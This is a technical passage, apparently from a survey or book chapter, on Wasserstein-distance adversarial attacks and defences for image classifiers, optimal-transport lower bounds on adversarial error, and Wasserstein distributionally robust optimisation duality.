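When each image is a single row, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows' running totals. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) uses this shortcut to motivate a defence. The even spread has running totals 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the other row has 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the distance is $0.75+0.5+0.25=1.5$.

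Both norms give the same value whether the bright pixel moves by one place or three, because they compare only pixels at the same position in the two images. The pixel transport distance increases with how far the bright pixel moves. It is infinite when the image is dimmed, because a transport plan can't remove brightness.

### The 2019 attack

Wong and colleagues use PGD to look for the worst image within a pixel-transport ball, stepping in the direction of the gradient's sign. The hard part is the projection, which replaces an image $w$ that has stepped outside the ball with the nearest image $z$ inside it. Projecting onto a max-norm ball takes one clipping operation per pixel, but projecting onto a transport ball requires finding $z$ together with a plan that turns $x$ into $z$ at a transport cost of at most $\varepsilon$, and the plan has $n^2$ entries.

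To make this fast enough to repeat hundreds of times, they add an entropy term and solve

$$\min_{z,\ \Pi\ge0}\ \tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2+\tfrac1\lambda\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}$$

under the same constraints on $\Pi$, with $z$ as the destination and a total cost of at most $\varepsilon$. The solution has the form

$$\Pi_{ij}=e^{\alpha_i}\,e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}\,e^{\beta_j},$$

in which $\psi$ acts as a price on distance. The algorithm updates the three unknowns in turn. Updating $\alpha$ rescales the rows of the plan so that each pixel gives up exactly the brightness it had. Updating $\beta$ rescales the columns to match the projected image, and a Newton step on $\psi$ brings the cost of the plan towards $\varepsilon$. Alternating between rows and columns is the Sinkhorn iteration, a standard method for approximating transport distances, and the update of $\psi$ is an addition.

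A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels in each colour channel, so a full transport plan has over a million entries per channel. Wong and colleagues let each pixel's brightness move only within its own channel and a 5×5 window around the pixel, which cuts the number to about 25,600. This restriction can weaken the attack, but the perturbed image still stays within the Wasserstein ball.

A radius of 0.1 corresponds to moving 10 percent of an image's brightness by one pixel. At that radius, the attack reduced a standard ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.7 to 3 percent. Adversarial training against the same attack raised this accuracy to 76 percent, with 80.7 percent on clean images. A smaller network had been trained to be provably robust to max-norm changes of 2/255, but not against pixel transport, and its accuracy fell only from 66 to 61 percent.

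### Stronger attacks in 2020

Two groups soon showed that this attack fell far short of the worst case. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, tested the projection alone on two random vectors 0.797 apart. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should leave it at distance 0.5. The Sinkhorn method left it at distances between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the strength of the entropy term. A ball of radius 1 already contained the vector, so the method should have left it unchanged, but it still pulled the vector inwards.

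The entropy term favours plans that spread brightness out, so a plan can send brightness from one pixel to another and an equal amount back. Those moves use up the budget without changing the image. The effect accumulates inside PGD. If the gradient steps are small, each projection moves the image back towards the original and the attack stalls.

Wu and colleagues optimize the transport plan instead of the image. For a given penalty on distance, the projection splits into a separate small problem for each row of the plan, each with a known exact solution. The algorithm finds the right penalty by bisection, raising it when the plan exceeds the distance limit and lowering it otherwise, which usually takes 15 rounds. They also give a Frank-Wolfe version, which replaces the projection with a linear problem and runs two to three times faster per round. The table shows the accuracy of the undefended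 CIFAR-10 network under each attack.

| Attack | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.003 | Radius 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkhorn projection, 2019 settings | 93.0% | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| Sinkhorn projection, weaker entropy term | 89.9% | 78.3% | 65.6% |
| Exact projection | 30.3% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Frank-Wolfe | 33.5% | 7.2% | 3.7% |

The exact attack is roughly as effective at a radius of 0.005 as the original was at 0.1. Wu and colleagues also ran the first such attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where a radius of 0.001 cut a ResNet-50's accuracy to 9 percent on a sample of 100 images. Wong and colleagues had observed that their perturbations followed the shapes in the image, and took this as a sign that the transport ball captures image structure. Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the entropy term, because exact projection produces sparse perturbations that move only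 a few pixels, and strengthening the entropy term brings the shapes back.

Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, found a flaw in Wong and colleagues' definition of distance. Wong and colleagues had rescaled every image to sum to 1 before measuring distance, so an image and a dimmed copy were at distance zero. Dividing the brightness of MNIST digits by 30 made the adversarially trained model misclassify 86 percent of them. Hu and colleagues fixed this by requiring the original and altered images to have the same total brightness, a condition Wong and colleagues' algorithm already met in practice.

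Their other objection concerns pixels pushed above the maximum value of 1. The 2019 code clipped these, which can move the image out of the ball. This rarely mattered because that attack often used less than half of the allowed distance, but with stronger attacks, clipped images exceeded it by 50 percent on average. Hu and colleagues therefore built the pixel limit into the projection. They also took larger steps that use the size of the gradient as well as its sign. Their radii are sums over colour channels multiplied by the number of pixels, so they don't convert directly into the numbers above. At a radius of 100 in these units, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had 82 percent accuracy under the old attack and 20 percent under theirs. At 1,000, it had 77 percent under the old attack and 0 percent under theirs.

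The 76 percent accuracy reported in 2019 was therefore due more to a weak attack than to a strong defence. Adversarial training does help when the inner search is good. Wu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with their Frank-Wolfe attack and got 56.8 percent accuracy at radius 0.005 against all three attacks combined, compared with 41.2 percent for training with the Sinkhorn projection.

### Certified smoothing

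A certificate would end the race between attacks and defences, but the usual way of computing one fails for pixel transport. Many verifiers start with an interval of possible values for each pixel and push the intervals through the network. Wong and colleagues point out that an allowed transport plan can empty a single pixel or fill it from its neighbours, so every pixel's interval covers almost its whole range, even though no allowed plan could do this to all the pixels at once.

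Levine and Feizi avoid intervals by describing a change to an image as a list of flows between neighbouring pixels. In the four-pixel row there are three flows, and moving everything by one pixel is the list $(1,0,0)$. If the distance between pixels counts horizontal plus vertical steps, the pixel-transport distance equals the smallest possible sum of absolute flows. A transport budget thus becomes an $\ell_1$ budget on flows, for which randomized smoothing already had a certificate. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Levine and Feizi add the noise to the flows. If the answer has probability at least $p$ under noise of scale $\sigma$, no attack within

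$$\rho=\frac{\sigma}{4}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

can change it, where $\rho$ uses the same straight-line pixel distance as the 2019 attack.

Noise on flows does less damage than noise on pixels. If a classifier relies on the total brightness of a $k\times k$ patch, independent noise on each pixel gives that total a variance of $k^2\sigma^2$. With noise on flows, the variance is only $4k\sigma^2$, because flows inside the patch cancel and only those across its edge change the total. On MNIST, the best median certified radius was 0.0132 for flow noise, at 98.0 percent accuracy, compared with 0.0062 for pixel noise. On CIFAR-10, the best radius for flow noise was 0.000223, at 77.6 percent accuracy, which corresponds to moving about 0.02 percent of the brightness by one pixel.

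These radii are small partly because of the sampling. The experiments used 10,000 noisy copies per image at 95 percent confidence, and even if every copy gives the same answer, the formula yields a radius of only about $2\sigma$. Raising $\sigma$ increases this limit but soon ruins the accuracy of the underlying classifier. On MNIST the smoothed model withstood attacks about a hundred times larger than its certified radius, but these were 2019-era attacks, so some of that gap may be due to their weakness. The method hasn't transferred well to other data. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied it to time series and found that it helped somewhat against small attacks but gave no reasonable defence at a radius of around 0.06.

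### Shifts, rotations and blur

Small shifts and rotations motivated pixel transport because people barely notice them, yet they are large in any norm. Their transport distances are smaller, but still large compared with the radii above. Shifting a digit on a black background by one pixel gives a transport distance of exactly 1, as in the first row of the table, so a ball of radius 0.1 excludes the shifted image.

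Hu and colleagues tested whether their transport-robust models were more accurate under such changes. On CIFAR-10 the robust model scored 69.5 percent on slightly blurred images, against 35.1 percent for a standard model, and did somewhat better on images rotated by 20 degrees, with 70.6 against 64.1 percent. It did worse on smaller rotations and on shifts of up to a fifth of the image's width, and on MNIST it was less accurate on almost every test. They suspect that the radius within which current training protects is too small. They also suggest restricting the adversary to smooth movements, because a transport ball contains far more scrambled images than images that look shifted.

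### How the two notions nest

An adversary who alters every image in a dataset by at most $\varepsilon$ in pixel transport produces a new dataset in which each image has moved at most $\varepsilon$. We measure the distance between two labelled images by the pixel-transport distance $d_{\mathcal W}$, which is infinite if their labels or total brightness differ, and use it to build an infinity-Wasserstein distance between datasets. By the equivalence theorem, adversarial training against pixel transport then minimizes the worst risk over an infinity-Wasserstein ball around the training set. The proof from the previous section still works because it uses the norm only to show that the set of pairs of examples more than a given distance apart is open, which is also true for $d_{\mathcal W}$. This construction involves two couplings, an inner one that matches pixels of an image with pixels of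 its altered copy and an outer one that matches images in the old dataset with images in the new one.

Suppose half of a dataset consists of rows $(1,0,0,0)$ and half of rows $(0,0,1,0)$, all with the same label. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the adversary can move a tenth of the brightness in every row by one pixel. It cannot raise the share of $(1,0,0,0)$ rows from 50 to 51 percent, because the two kinds of row are a distance of 2 apart. If the limit of 0.1 applied to the average over the dataset instead of to each row, the adversary could move all the brightness in one row out of ten by one pixel and leave the rest unchanged.

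Several recent Wasserstein papers concern the outer level. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) trains against distributions in a Wasserstein ball around the data distribution. The attack in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) optimizes how much of each example's probability goes to each of several altered copies. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) models the adversary as a transport map over the whole data distribution.

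### Choosing the ground cost

The nesting separates the choice of how to measure the distance between two examples from the choice of whether to limit the longest move or the average one. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) calls the ground cost, which defines the distance between examples, "a powerful modeling tool", and the choice of this cost matters a lot for images.

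*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) summarizes an image by its histogram of grey levels, so the mass sits on levels of brightness instead of positions. The Wasserstein distance from an image to its low-contrast copy is 30.7, and the distance to a third image is 84.0, whereas the Kullback-Leibler divergence is smaller for the third image. Dimming the four-pixel row by 10 percent gives a histogram distance of 0.025, because a quarter of the pixels change by 0.1, and shifting it gives 0. Pixel transport does not allow the dimming and gives a distance of 1 for a shift of one pixel. But rearranging the pixels in any order also gives a histogram distance of 0, so this distance would be a poor choice for adversarial training of an image classifier. An adversary could scramble a picture beyond recognition while the histogram distance stayed at 0, and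 the classifier would still have to give the original label.

*Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) takes an intermediate approach and treats an image as a collection of patches. Swapping two patches produces an image at distance zero from the original, whereas the pixel transport distance between the two is positive. Given a photograph of a volcano, the paper's attack generates pictures with one or more volcanoes of different sizes and in different places. The attack is trained with the distance as a penalty rather than a hard limit, so it doesn't define a fixed ball within which to evaluate a model.

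Kumar and colleagues start from the changes they expect. They choose a family of transformations with numerical parameters and define the distance between two images as the size of the smallest parameter that turns one into the other, or infinity if none does. For colour shifts the parameters are the powers of two that multiply the red, green and blue channels before rescaling. A parameter of 1 for red and 0 for the other two doubles red relative to them. Pixel transport within channels forbids this change altogether. Their defence applies a random transformation from the same family to each input before classifying it. If the random parameters are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, a shift of average size $\varepsilon$ changes the model's expected accuracy by at most

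$$\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big),$$

where erf is the error function. An average shift of half a standard deviation therefore costs at most 20 points. The guarantee holds for any underlying network and needs only one random draw per input, but a blurred photograph is infinitely far from the original in the colour-shift distance, so the bound gives no protection against blur.

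## The lowest adversarial error any classifier can reach

Suppose a modeller has chosen a distance and lets the adversary move each example by at most $\varepsilon$. If two examples have different labels and lie at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, no classifier can get both right under attack, whatever its architecture and however much data it learned from. The point halfway between them is within $\varepsilon$ of both, so the adversary can turn either example into that point. The classifier gives the point a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the two examples.

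Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this observation into an exact formula for the lowest adversarial error on two classes. The formula uses the 0-1 loss and, like the adversarial risk defined earlier, keeps each example's original label.

### Pairing the two classes

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the input distributions of two equally likely classes. Take any coupling $\pi$ of them, which here pairs examples of class A with examples of class B, and charge a pair 1 if its members are too far apart to conflict:

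$$c_\varepsilon(x,x')=\mathbf 1\{\|x-x'\|>2\varepsilon\},\qquad D_\varepsilon(p_A,p_B)=\min_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\big[c_\varepsilon(x,x')\big].$$

So $D_\varepsilon$ is an optimal transport cost in which a move of up to $2\varepsilon$ is free and any longer move costs 1. The theorem states that

$$\min_h R_\varepsilon(h)=\tfrac12\big(1-D_\varepsilon(p_A,p_B)\big),$$

where $h$ ranges over all measurable classifiers. If a model family contains only some of these, the right side is still a lower bound on its error. With no adversary, $D_0$ is the total variation distance and the formula gives the ordinary Bayes error, the lowest error possible on unaltered data.

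To see that no classifier does better, call an example secure if $h$ gives the correct label to every input within $\varepsilon$ of it. At most one member of a conflicting pair is secure, so for every pair

$$\mathbf 1\{x\text{ secure}\}+\mathbf 1\{x'\text{ secure}\}\ \le\ 1+c_\varepsilon(x,x').$$

Averaging the left side over the coupling gives the sum of the adversarial accuracies on the two classes, which is $2(1-R_\varepsilon(h))$. Hence $R_\varepsilon(h)\ge\frac12(1-\mathbb E_\pi[c_\varepsilon])$ for every coupling $\pi$, and the coupling that minimizes $\mathbb E_\pi[c_\varepsilon]$ gives the strongest bound.

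The other half of the proof needs a classifier that reaches the bound, and this is where duality comes in. Kantorovich duality equates the minimum transport cost with the maximum of $\mathbb E_{p_B}[g]-\mathbb E_{p_A}[f]$ over functions that satisfy $g(x')-f(x)\le c_\varepsilon(x,x')$ for all pairs. When every cost is 0 or 1, it is enough to consider functions that take only the values 0 and 1, and the dual problem becomes a search over sets:

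$$D_\varepsilon(p_A,p_B)=\sup_{S\text{ closed}}\big\{p_B(S)-p_A(S^{2\varepsilon})\big\},$$

where $S^{2\varepsilon}$ contains every point within $2\varepsilon$ of $S$. Given a set $S$ that attains the supremum, label as B every input within $\varepsilon$ of $S$ and label everything else A. All the class B examples in $S$ are then secure. An example of class A fails to be secure only if some input lies within $\varepsilon$ of both the example and $S$, which puts the example within $2\varepsilon$ of $S$. The two accuracies therefore add up to at least $p_B(S)+1-p_A(S^{2\varepsilon})=1+D_\varepsilon$, and the error is at most $\frac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$.

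Bhagoji and colleagues build the 0-1 functions by following chains of pairs through an optimal coupling, and prove that some classifier attains the minimum. Pydi and Jog gave a shorter proof in 2019 that gets the formula over sets from Strassen's theorem. The 2019 theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues also covers adversaries whose reach is not a norm ball, where two examples conflict whenever the adversary can turn both into the same input.

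### Six examples on a line

For finite samples of equal size, the transport problem amounts to matching examples of one class with examples of the other. Suppose class A has examples at 0, 1 and 5, class B has examples at 1.5, 4 and 9, and the budget is 0.6. Examples of different classes conflict if they are at most 1.2 apart, which is true of 1 and 1.5 and of 5 and 4. These two pairs share no example, so every classifier misclassifies at least two of the six examples under attack. The best coupling pairs 1 with 1.5, 5 with 4, and 0 with 9. Only the last pair is more than 1.2 apart, so $D_\varepsilon=1/3$ and the lowest error is $\frac12(1-\frac13)=\frac13$.

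A classifier that predicts A below 7 and B above it reaches this error, misclassifying only the examples at 1.5 and 4. With no adversary, the natural classifier puts its boundaries halfway between neighbours of different classes, at 1.25, 4.5 and 7, and makes no errors. With a budget of 0.6, the adversary can push the examples at 1, 1.5, 4 and 5 across a boundary, so the natural classifier gets those four wrong.

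| Budget | Conflicting pairs | Largest matching | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 to just under 0.5 | 1 with 1.5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.75 | also 5 with 4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 0.75 to just under 2 | also 0 with 1.5, and later 1 with 4 and others | 2 | 1/3 |
| 2 or more | also 5 with 9, and later the rest | 3 | 1/2 |

Counting conflicts would overstate the error. At a budget of 0.75, the example at 1.5 conflicts with those at 0 and 1, but a classifier can get both of those right by giving up only the example at 1.5. By the König-Egerváry theorem, the number of edges in the largest matching of a two-sided graph equals the number of vertices in the smallest set that touches every edge. The edges here are conflicts, so the size of the largest matching is the minimum number of examples a classifier has to give up.

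The pairing that minimizes the Wasserstein distances is of little use here. It matches the examples in order, 0 with 1.5, 1 with 4 and 5 with 9, and at a budget of 0.6 none of these pairs conflicts. The optimal coupling for $D_\varepsilon$ accepts one very long move in exchange for two short ones, since a move of 9 costs no more than a move of 1.3. Pydi and Jog derive a lower bound from the $p$-Wasserstein distance anyway,

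$$\min_h R_\varepsilon(h)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(1-\big(W_p(p_A,p_B)/2\varepsilon\big)^p\Big),$$

but they warn that it is often too loose to use. In the example $W_1$ is 2.83, so at a budget of 2 the bound is 0.15 and the true minimum is 0.5. The infinity-Wasserstein distance does give an exact condition. For classes with bounded inputs, they prove that no classifier beats a coin toss precisely when $W_\infty(p_A,p_B)\le2\varepsilon$. Here $W_\infty$ is 4, which is why the error reaches 1/2 at a budget of 2.

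### Unequal classes and the game

If class A is $T$ times as common as class B, with $T\ge1$, there is more of A than B can be paired with. In their 2022 paper, Pydi and Jog extended the formula by letting the coupling choose which part of A to use:

$$\min_h R_\varepsilon(h)=\frac{1}{T+1}\Big(1-\min_{q\,\le\,T p_A}D_\varepsilon(q,p_B)\Big),$$

where $q$ is a probability distribution that puts at most $T$ times as much mass as $p_A$ on any set. Add a fourth class A example at 8.5 to the line, so that $T=4/3$. With a budget of 0.6 it conflicts with the example at 9, and every class B example now has its own partner. The minimum error is 3/7, which a classifier reaches by answering A every time.

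They also study the problem as a game. The classifier picks a decision region, and the adversary picks two new class distributions, each within infinity-Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. In adversarial training the adversary responds to a known classifier, and moving second can never hurt it. They show that in Euclidean space the adversary gains nothing by moving second, because the game has a pure Nash equilibrium. This is a decision region and a pair of distributions, chosen without randomizing, such that neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

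In the six-example problem, the adversary can commit in advance to moving 1 and 1.5 to 1.25, and 5 and 4 to 4.5. Each merged point holds one example of each class, so every classifier misclassifies at least two examples. The classifier that switches from A to B at 7 misclassifies exactly two against any adversary with this budget. The transport cost $D_\varepsilon$ is therefore also the smallest total variation distance the adversary can leave between the two classes. An earlier paper had proved that no equilibrium exists when the adversary is penalized for its moves, and Pydi and Jog attribute the difference to the hard limit they place on the moves instead. They also prove that the two orders of play give the same error in more general spaces, provided that any two points have a midpoint, but there they guarantee only approximate equilibria.

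They suggest that knowing the worst pair of distributions could lead to new ways of training robust models. That pair determines the lowest possible error, but training on it alone would not be enough, because many classifiers reach that error on the pair without being robust. For example, the natural classifier with boundaries at 1.25, 4.5 and 7 misclassifies only two examples in the merged data, the fewest possible, but misclassifies four when an adversary responds to it.

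### Gaussian classes

When the two classes are Gaussian with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, Bhagoji and colleagues solve the problem completely. Let $Q(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. For $\varepsilon$ below $\|\mu\|$, the minimum error is

$$Q(\alpha),\qquad \alpha=\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\sqrt{(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)}.$$

The adversary shifts all of one class by $-z$ and all of the other by $z$, which leaves two Gaussians with means $\mu-z$ and $-(\mu-z)$. A coupling that pairs the mass where these overlap shows that no classifier has an error below $Q(\alpha)$. On the other side, the linear classifier that predicts the sign of $w^\top x$ has adversarial error

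$$Q\!\left(\frac{w^\top\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_*}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm, the sum of absolute values if the budget is in the max norm. Convex duality produces a $w$ for which the fraction equals $\alpha$, so nothing nonlinear can improve on the best linear classifier.

The best $w$ can change with the budget. Suppose $\Sigma$ is the identity, the mean is 1 in one feature and 0.2 in each of a hundred others, and the adversary can change every feature by up to 0.2. It can then shift the mean of each of the hundred weak features to zero, so the most robust classifier uses only the strong one.

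| Classifier | Error without an adversary | Error at budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights each feature by its mean | 1.3% | 36.0% |
| Uses only the strong feature | 15.9% | 21.2% |

Each row is optimal for one column, so the trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy is unavoidable here, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues trace it to a mismatch between the adversary's norm and the shape of the data. With a Euclidean budget and identity covariance, $z$ points along $\mu$ and the same classifier is optimal at every budget up to $\|\mu\|$. Beyond that, no classifier has lower adversarial error than one that always predicts the same class.

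Pydi and Jog work out the case of one-dimensional Gaussians with different variances, where the best classifier assigns the outer regions to the class with the larger variance. With both means at 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, the boundaries without an adversary lie at $\pm1.36$ and the error is 0.34. With an adversarial budget of 0.5, the boundaries move out to $\pm2.35$ and the error rises to 0.455. In their examples, the optimal region is easy to find, and most of the work is in constructing a coupling that proves it optimal, here by cutting the line into five intervals and transporting each one separately.

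### More than two classes

With three classes, an adversary may be able to move one example of each to the same point, and the classifier then misclassifies at least two of the three. The lowest error depends on more than which pairs of examples can be moved to the same point. Suppose three examples, one from each class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side $s$ in the plane. Under a Euclidean budget of $\varepsilon$, any two can meet if $s\le2\varepsilon$, but all three can meet only if $s\le\sqrt3\,\varepsilon$. Between these values, a deterministic classifier still misclassifies at least two of the three. A classifier that chooses between the two possible labels with equal probability wherever two examples can meet is right half of the time on every example, so its expected error is 1/2 instead of 2/3. With two classes, randomizing doesn't lower the minimum error.

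García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, therefore allow randomized classifiers and compute the minimum through multimarginal optimal transport, which couples more than two distributions at once. For a finite dataset this is a linear program. It has one variable $w_\iota$ for each set $\iota$ of examples with different labels that the adversary can bring to a common point, including sets of a single example:

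$$\min_{w\ge0}\ \sum_\iota w_\iota\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{\iota\ni z}w_\iota=\mu(z)\ \text{ for every example }z,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the weight of example $z$ in the data. The lowest adversarial error is 1 minus this value. At each common point the classifier can be right about only one label, so the total weight of the sets is the accuracy the adversary has to concede. In the triangle whose corners conflict only in pairs, the solution puts 1/6 on each pair. The sum is 1/2, and so is the error.

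For ten classes of 100 examples, the unrestricted transport problem has about $10^{23}$ variables. One way to reduce it is to build the feasible sets upwards from pairs, discarding any set whose members cannot all be perturbed to a common point within the budget. This leaves the optimal value unchanged, and few sets remain when the budget is small. For the max norm, the check is an intersection of boxes. A second reduction ignores sets with more than $L$ examples. This can only raise the value of the program, so the resulting error is still a valid lower bound, but it may be weaker. If all three corners of the triangle could be perturbed to a common point, the exact error would be 2/3, while the version with $L=2$ would give 1/2.

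García Trillos and colleagues tested the method on samples from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten classes of 100 images each. The bounds for $L=2$ and $L=3$ were nearly identical as long as the error was below 0.3. They also give an approximate method, based on Sinkhorn iterations, that is faster than the linear program. Dai and co-authors had independently reached an equivalent problem in 2023. They represent the examples as vertices of a "conflict hypergraph", whose edges can join more than two vertices, and they also explored truncation. According to García Trillos and colleagues, Dai and co-authors did not provide algorithms tailored to the problem.

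### Bounds on image datasets

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the two-class theorem to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. From each they took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7, computed the distance between every two images from different classes, and found the largest matching that pairs only images no further apart than twice the budget, with all distances Euclidean. They compared the result with networks trained against PGD, using a small convolutional network for the first two datasets and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

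The networks' error exceeded the bound, and the gap grew with the budget, most on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging beyond budgets of about 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The error and the bound come from the same images, so a failure to generalize can't explain the gap. The true gap may be larger, because PGD can miss the worst perturbation.

They suspect that training breaks down because the perturbed data cluster near the decision boundary. However, the CIFAR-10 result is hard to explain by overlapping classes. The bound reached chance on CIFAR-10 only at a much larger budget than on the other two datasets. Pydi and Jog ran the same calculation on classes 3 and 5 and found a bound of 0 on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 3, twice the budget at which training had failed on classes 3 and 7. If the two pairs of classes behave alike, as both groups report for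 the pairs they tried, a perfectly robust classifier of those training images exists and PGD training did not find it.

The bounds give almost no information for the max norm. At a budget of 8/255, two images do not conflict if even one pixel value differs by more than 16/255. Bhagoji and colleagues' bound for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost always 0 until the budget reached 0.5, where the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Pydi and Jog found a bound of 0 on CIFAR-10 even at 40/255, five times the common budget. Both Bhagoji and colleagues and García Trillos and colleagues propose using such bounds to judge which budgets are reasonable, but a bound of 0 cannot rule out any of the usual max-norm budgets.

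A bound of 0 on a sample doesn't imply a bound of 0 on the population. The sample's minimum error is that of the classifier that best fits the sample, so on average it is no higher than the population's minimum. A clearly positive bound is therefore evidence that the population's minimum is also positive, but a bound of 0 may just reflect how sparsely a few thousand images fill the space.

Pydi and Jog tried to get around this by placing a Gaussian on every image. With a standard deviation of $\sigma^*$, half the mean distance between images of the two classes, the CIFAR-10 bound at a Euclidean budget of 3 rises from 0 to 0.25. This calculation limits the error on noisy images, although they present it as a limit on any algorithm trained with such noise. The noise is also very large compared with pixel values, which run only from 0 to 1. For two images at the mean distance $2\sigma^*$, the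 Gaussian formula gives an error of $Q(1-3/\sigma^*)$, which is 0.25 when $\sigma^*$ is about 9.

The four-example regression shows that the lowest adversarial risk any predictor can reach may be far below what a given kind of model can reach. With a budget of 0.5, the adversary can move neighbouring inputs to the same point. If two examples with labels $y$ and $y'$ can be moved to the same point, any prediction there gives them a combined squared loss of at least $(y-y')^2/2$. Pairing the first example with the second and the third with the fourth gives a total of $0.5+4.5=5$. Averaged over the four examples, this means every predictor has an adversarial risk of at least 1.25, while the model $\hat y=x$ has 1.75. At a budget of 0.49, no two inputs can be moved to the same point, and the minimum drops to 0 because a step function can output the correct label throughout each example's interval.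 The model $\hat y=x$ still has a risk of 1.73, and even the best straight line has an average loss of 0.3 without an adversary.

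## Wasserstein balls with an average perturbation budget

The lower bounds of the previous section assume an adversary who may move each example by at most $\varepsilon$. A Wasserstein ball of finite order limits only an average. For $p\ge1$ and a radius $\rho$, the $p$-Wasserstein ball around the nominal distribution $\hat P$ is

$$\mathcal B_p(\rho)=\{Q:\ W_p(Q,\hat P)\le\rho\}.$$

A distribution $Q$ lies in the $p$-Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around $\hat P$ when some coupling turns $\hat P$ into $Q$ and the average $p$-th power of the distance moved is at most $\rho^p$. With $n$ training examples, the adversary has a total budget of $n\rho^p$, which it can divide unevenly among them. For 100 examples, $p=2$ and $\rho=0.5$, the total is 25, enough to move every example by 0.5 or a single example by 5. The adversary can also split an example and move only part of its mass. If it moves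 only a fraction $m$ of the total mass, that fraction can travel as far as $\rho/m^{1/p}$, which grows without limit as $m$ shrinks.

At equal radius this adversary is at least as strong as the pointwise one. If a coupling moves no mass further than $\rho$, the average of $d^p$ is at most $\rho^p$, so the infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ lies inside $\mathcal B_p(\rho)$. By Jensen's inequality, balls of larger finite order also lie inside those of smaller order at the same radius, so the worst risk at a fixed radius never rises with $p$. A pointwise adversary with a larger radius can be stronger. In the four-example regression, a pointwise budget of 1 gives an adversarial risk of 3, while the worst risk for $p=2$ and a radius of 0.5 is 2.25, as we will show.

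A Wasserstein ball of finite order can contain the rise in night scenes from 10 to 10.1 percent, which fell outside the infinity-Wasserstein ball. If each label keeps its share of the data and the extra 0.1 percent of the mass moves a distance $D$ from the daytime images, the 1-Wasserstein distance is at most $0.001D$ and the 2-Wasserstein distance is at most about $0.03D$. Transport still cannot change labels, so no ball of any order contains a reweighting of the four regression examples.

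### Duality

Computing the worst risk over the ball directly means searching infinitely many distributions. Strong duality replaces this with a search for one number. Write $z$ for an example $(x,y)$ and $d$ for the distance between examples. For $\rho>0$,

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal B_p(\rho)}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho^p+\mathbb E_{\hat z\sim\hat P}\Big[\sup_z\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,d(z,\hat z)^p\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

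The multiplier $\gamma$ sets the penalty for moving an example. For each example $\hat z$, the adversary picks the point $z$ that maximizes the loss minus the penalty for moving there. Staying at $\hat z$ incurs no penalty, so the maximum is never below the example's current loss. The term $\gamma\rho^p$ is the average penalty when the whole budget is used. A small $\gamma$ makes the expectation large and a large $\gamma$ makes $\gamma\rho^p$ large, and the minimum lies where the two balance. Blanchet and Murthy (2016) point out in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* that the only distribution on the right side is $\hat P$, which the modeller knows and can sample from. Fixing $\gamma$ in advance gives the penalized problem that Sinha and colleagues solve for neural networks.

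Every price gives an upper bound on the worst risk. If a coupling $\pi$ of $\hat P$ and $Q$ stays within the budget, then

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \mathbb E_\pi\big[\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,d(z,\hat z)^p\big]+\gamma\rho^p,$$

because the average cost is at most $\rho^p$, and replacing the bracket by its supremum over $z$ can only increase it. The harder part is to show that some price makes the bound tight. A short argument comes from Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Let $L(b)$ be the worst risk when the average cost may be at most $b=\rho^p$. The function $L$ is concave. To see this, take one distribution with cost $b_1$ and another with cost $b_2$. Mixing them half and half gives a distribution with cost at most $(b_1+b_2)/2$, and its risk is the average of the two risks.

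A concave function on the positive numbers is the minimum of the straight lines that lie above it. The lowest such line with slope $\gamma$ has intercept

$$h(\gamma)=\sup_{b\ge0}\{L(b)-\gamma b\},\qquad\text{so}\qquad L(b)=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\{\gamma b+h(\gamma)\}.$$

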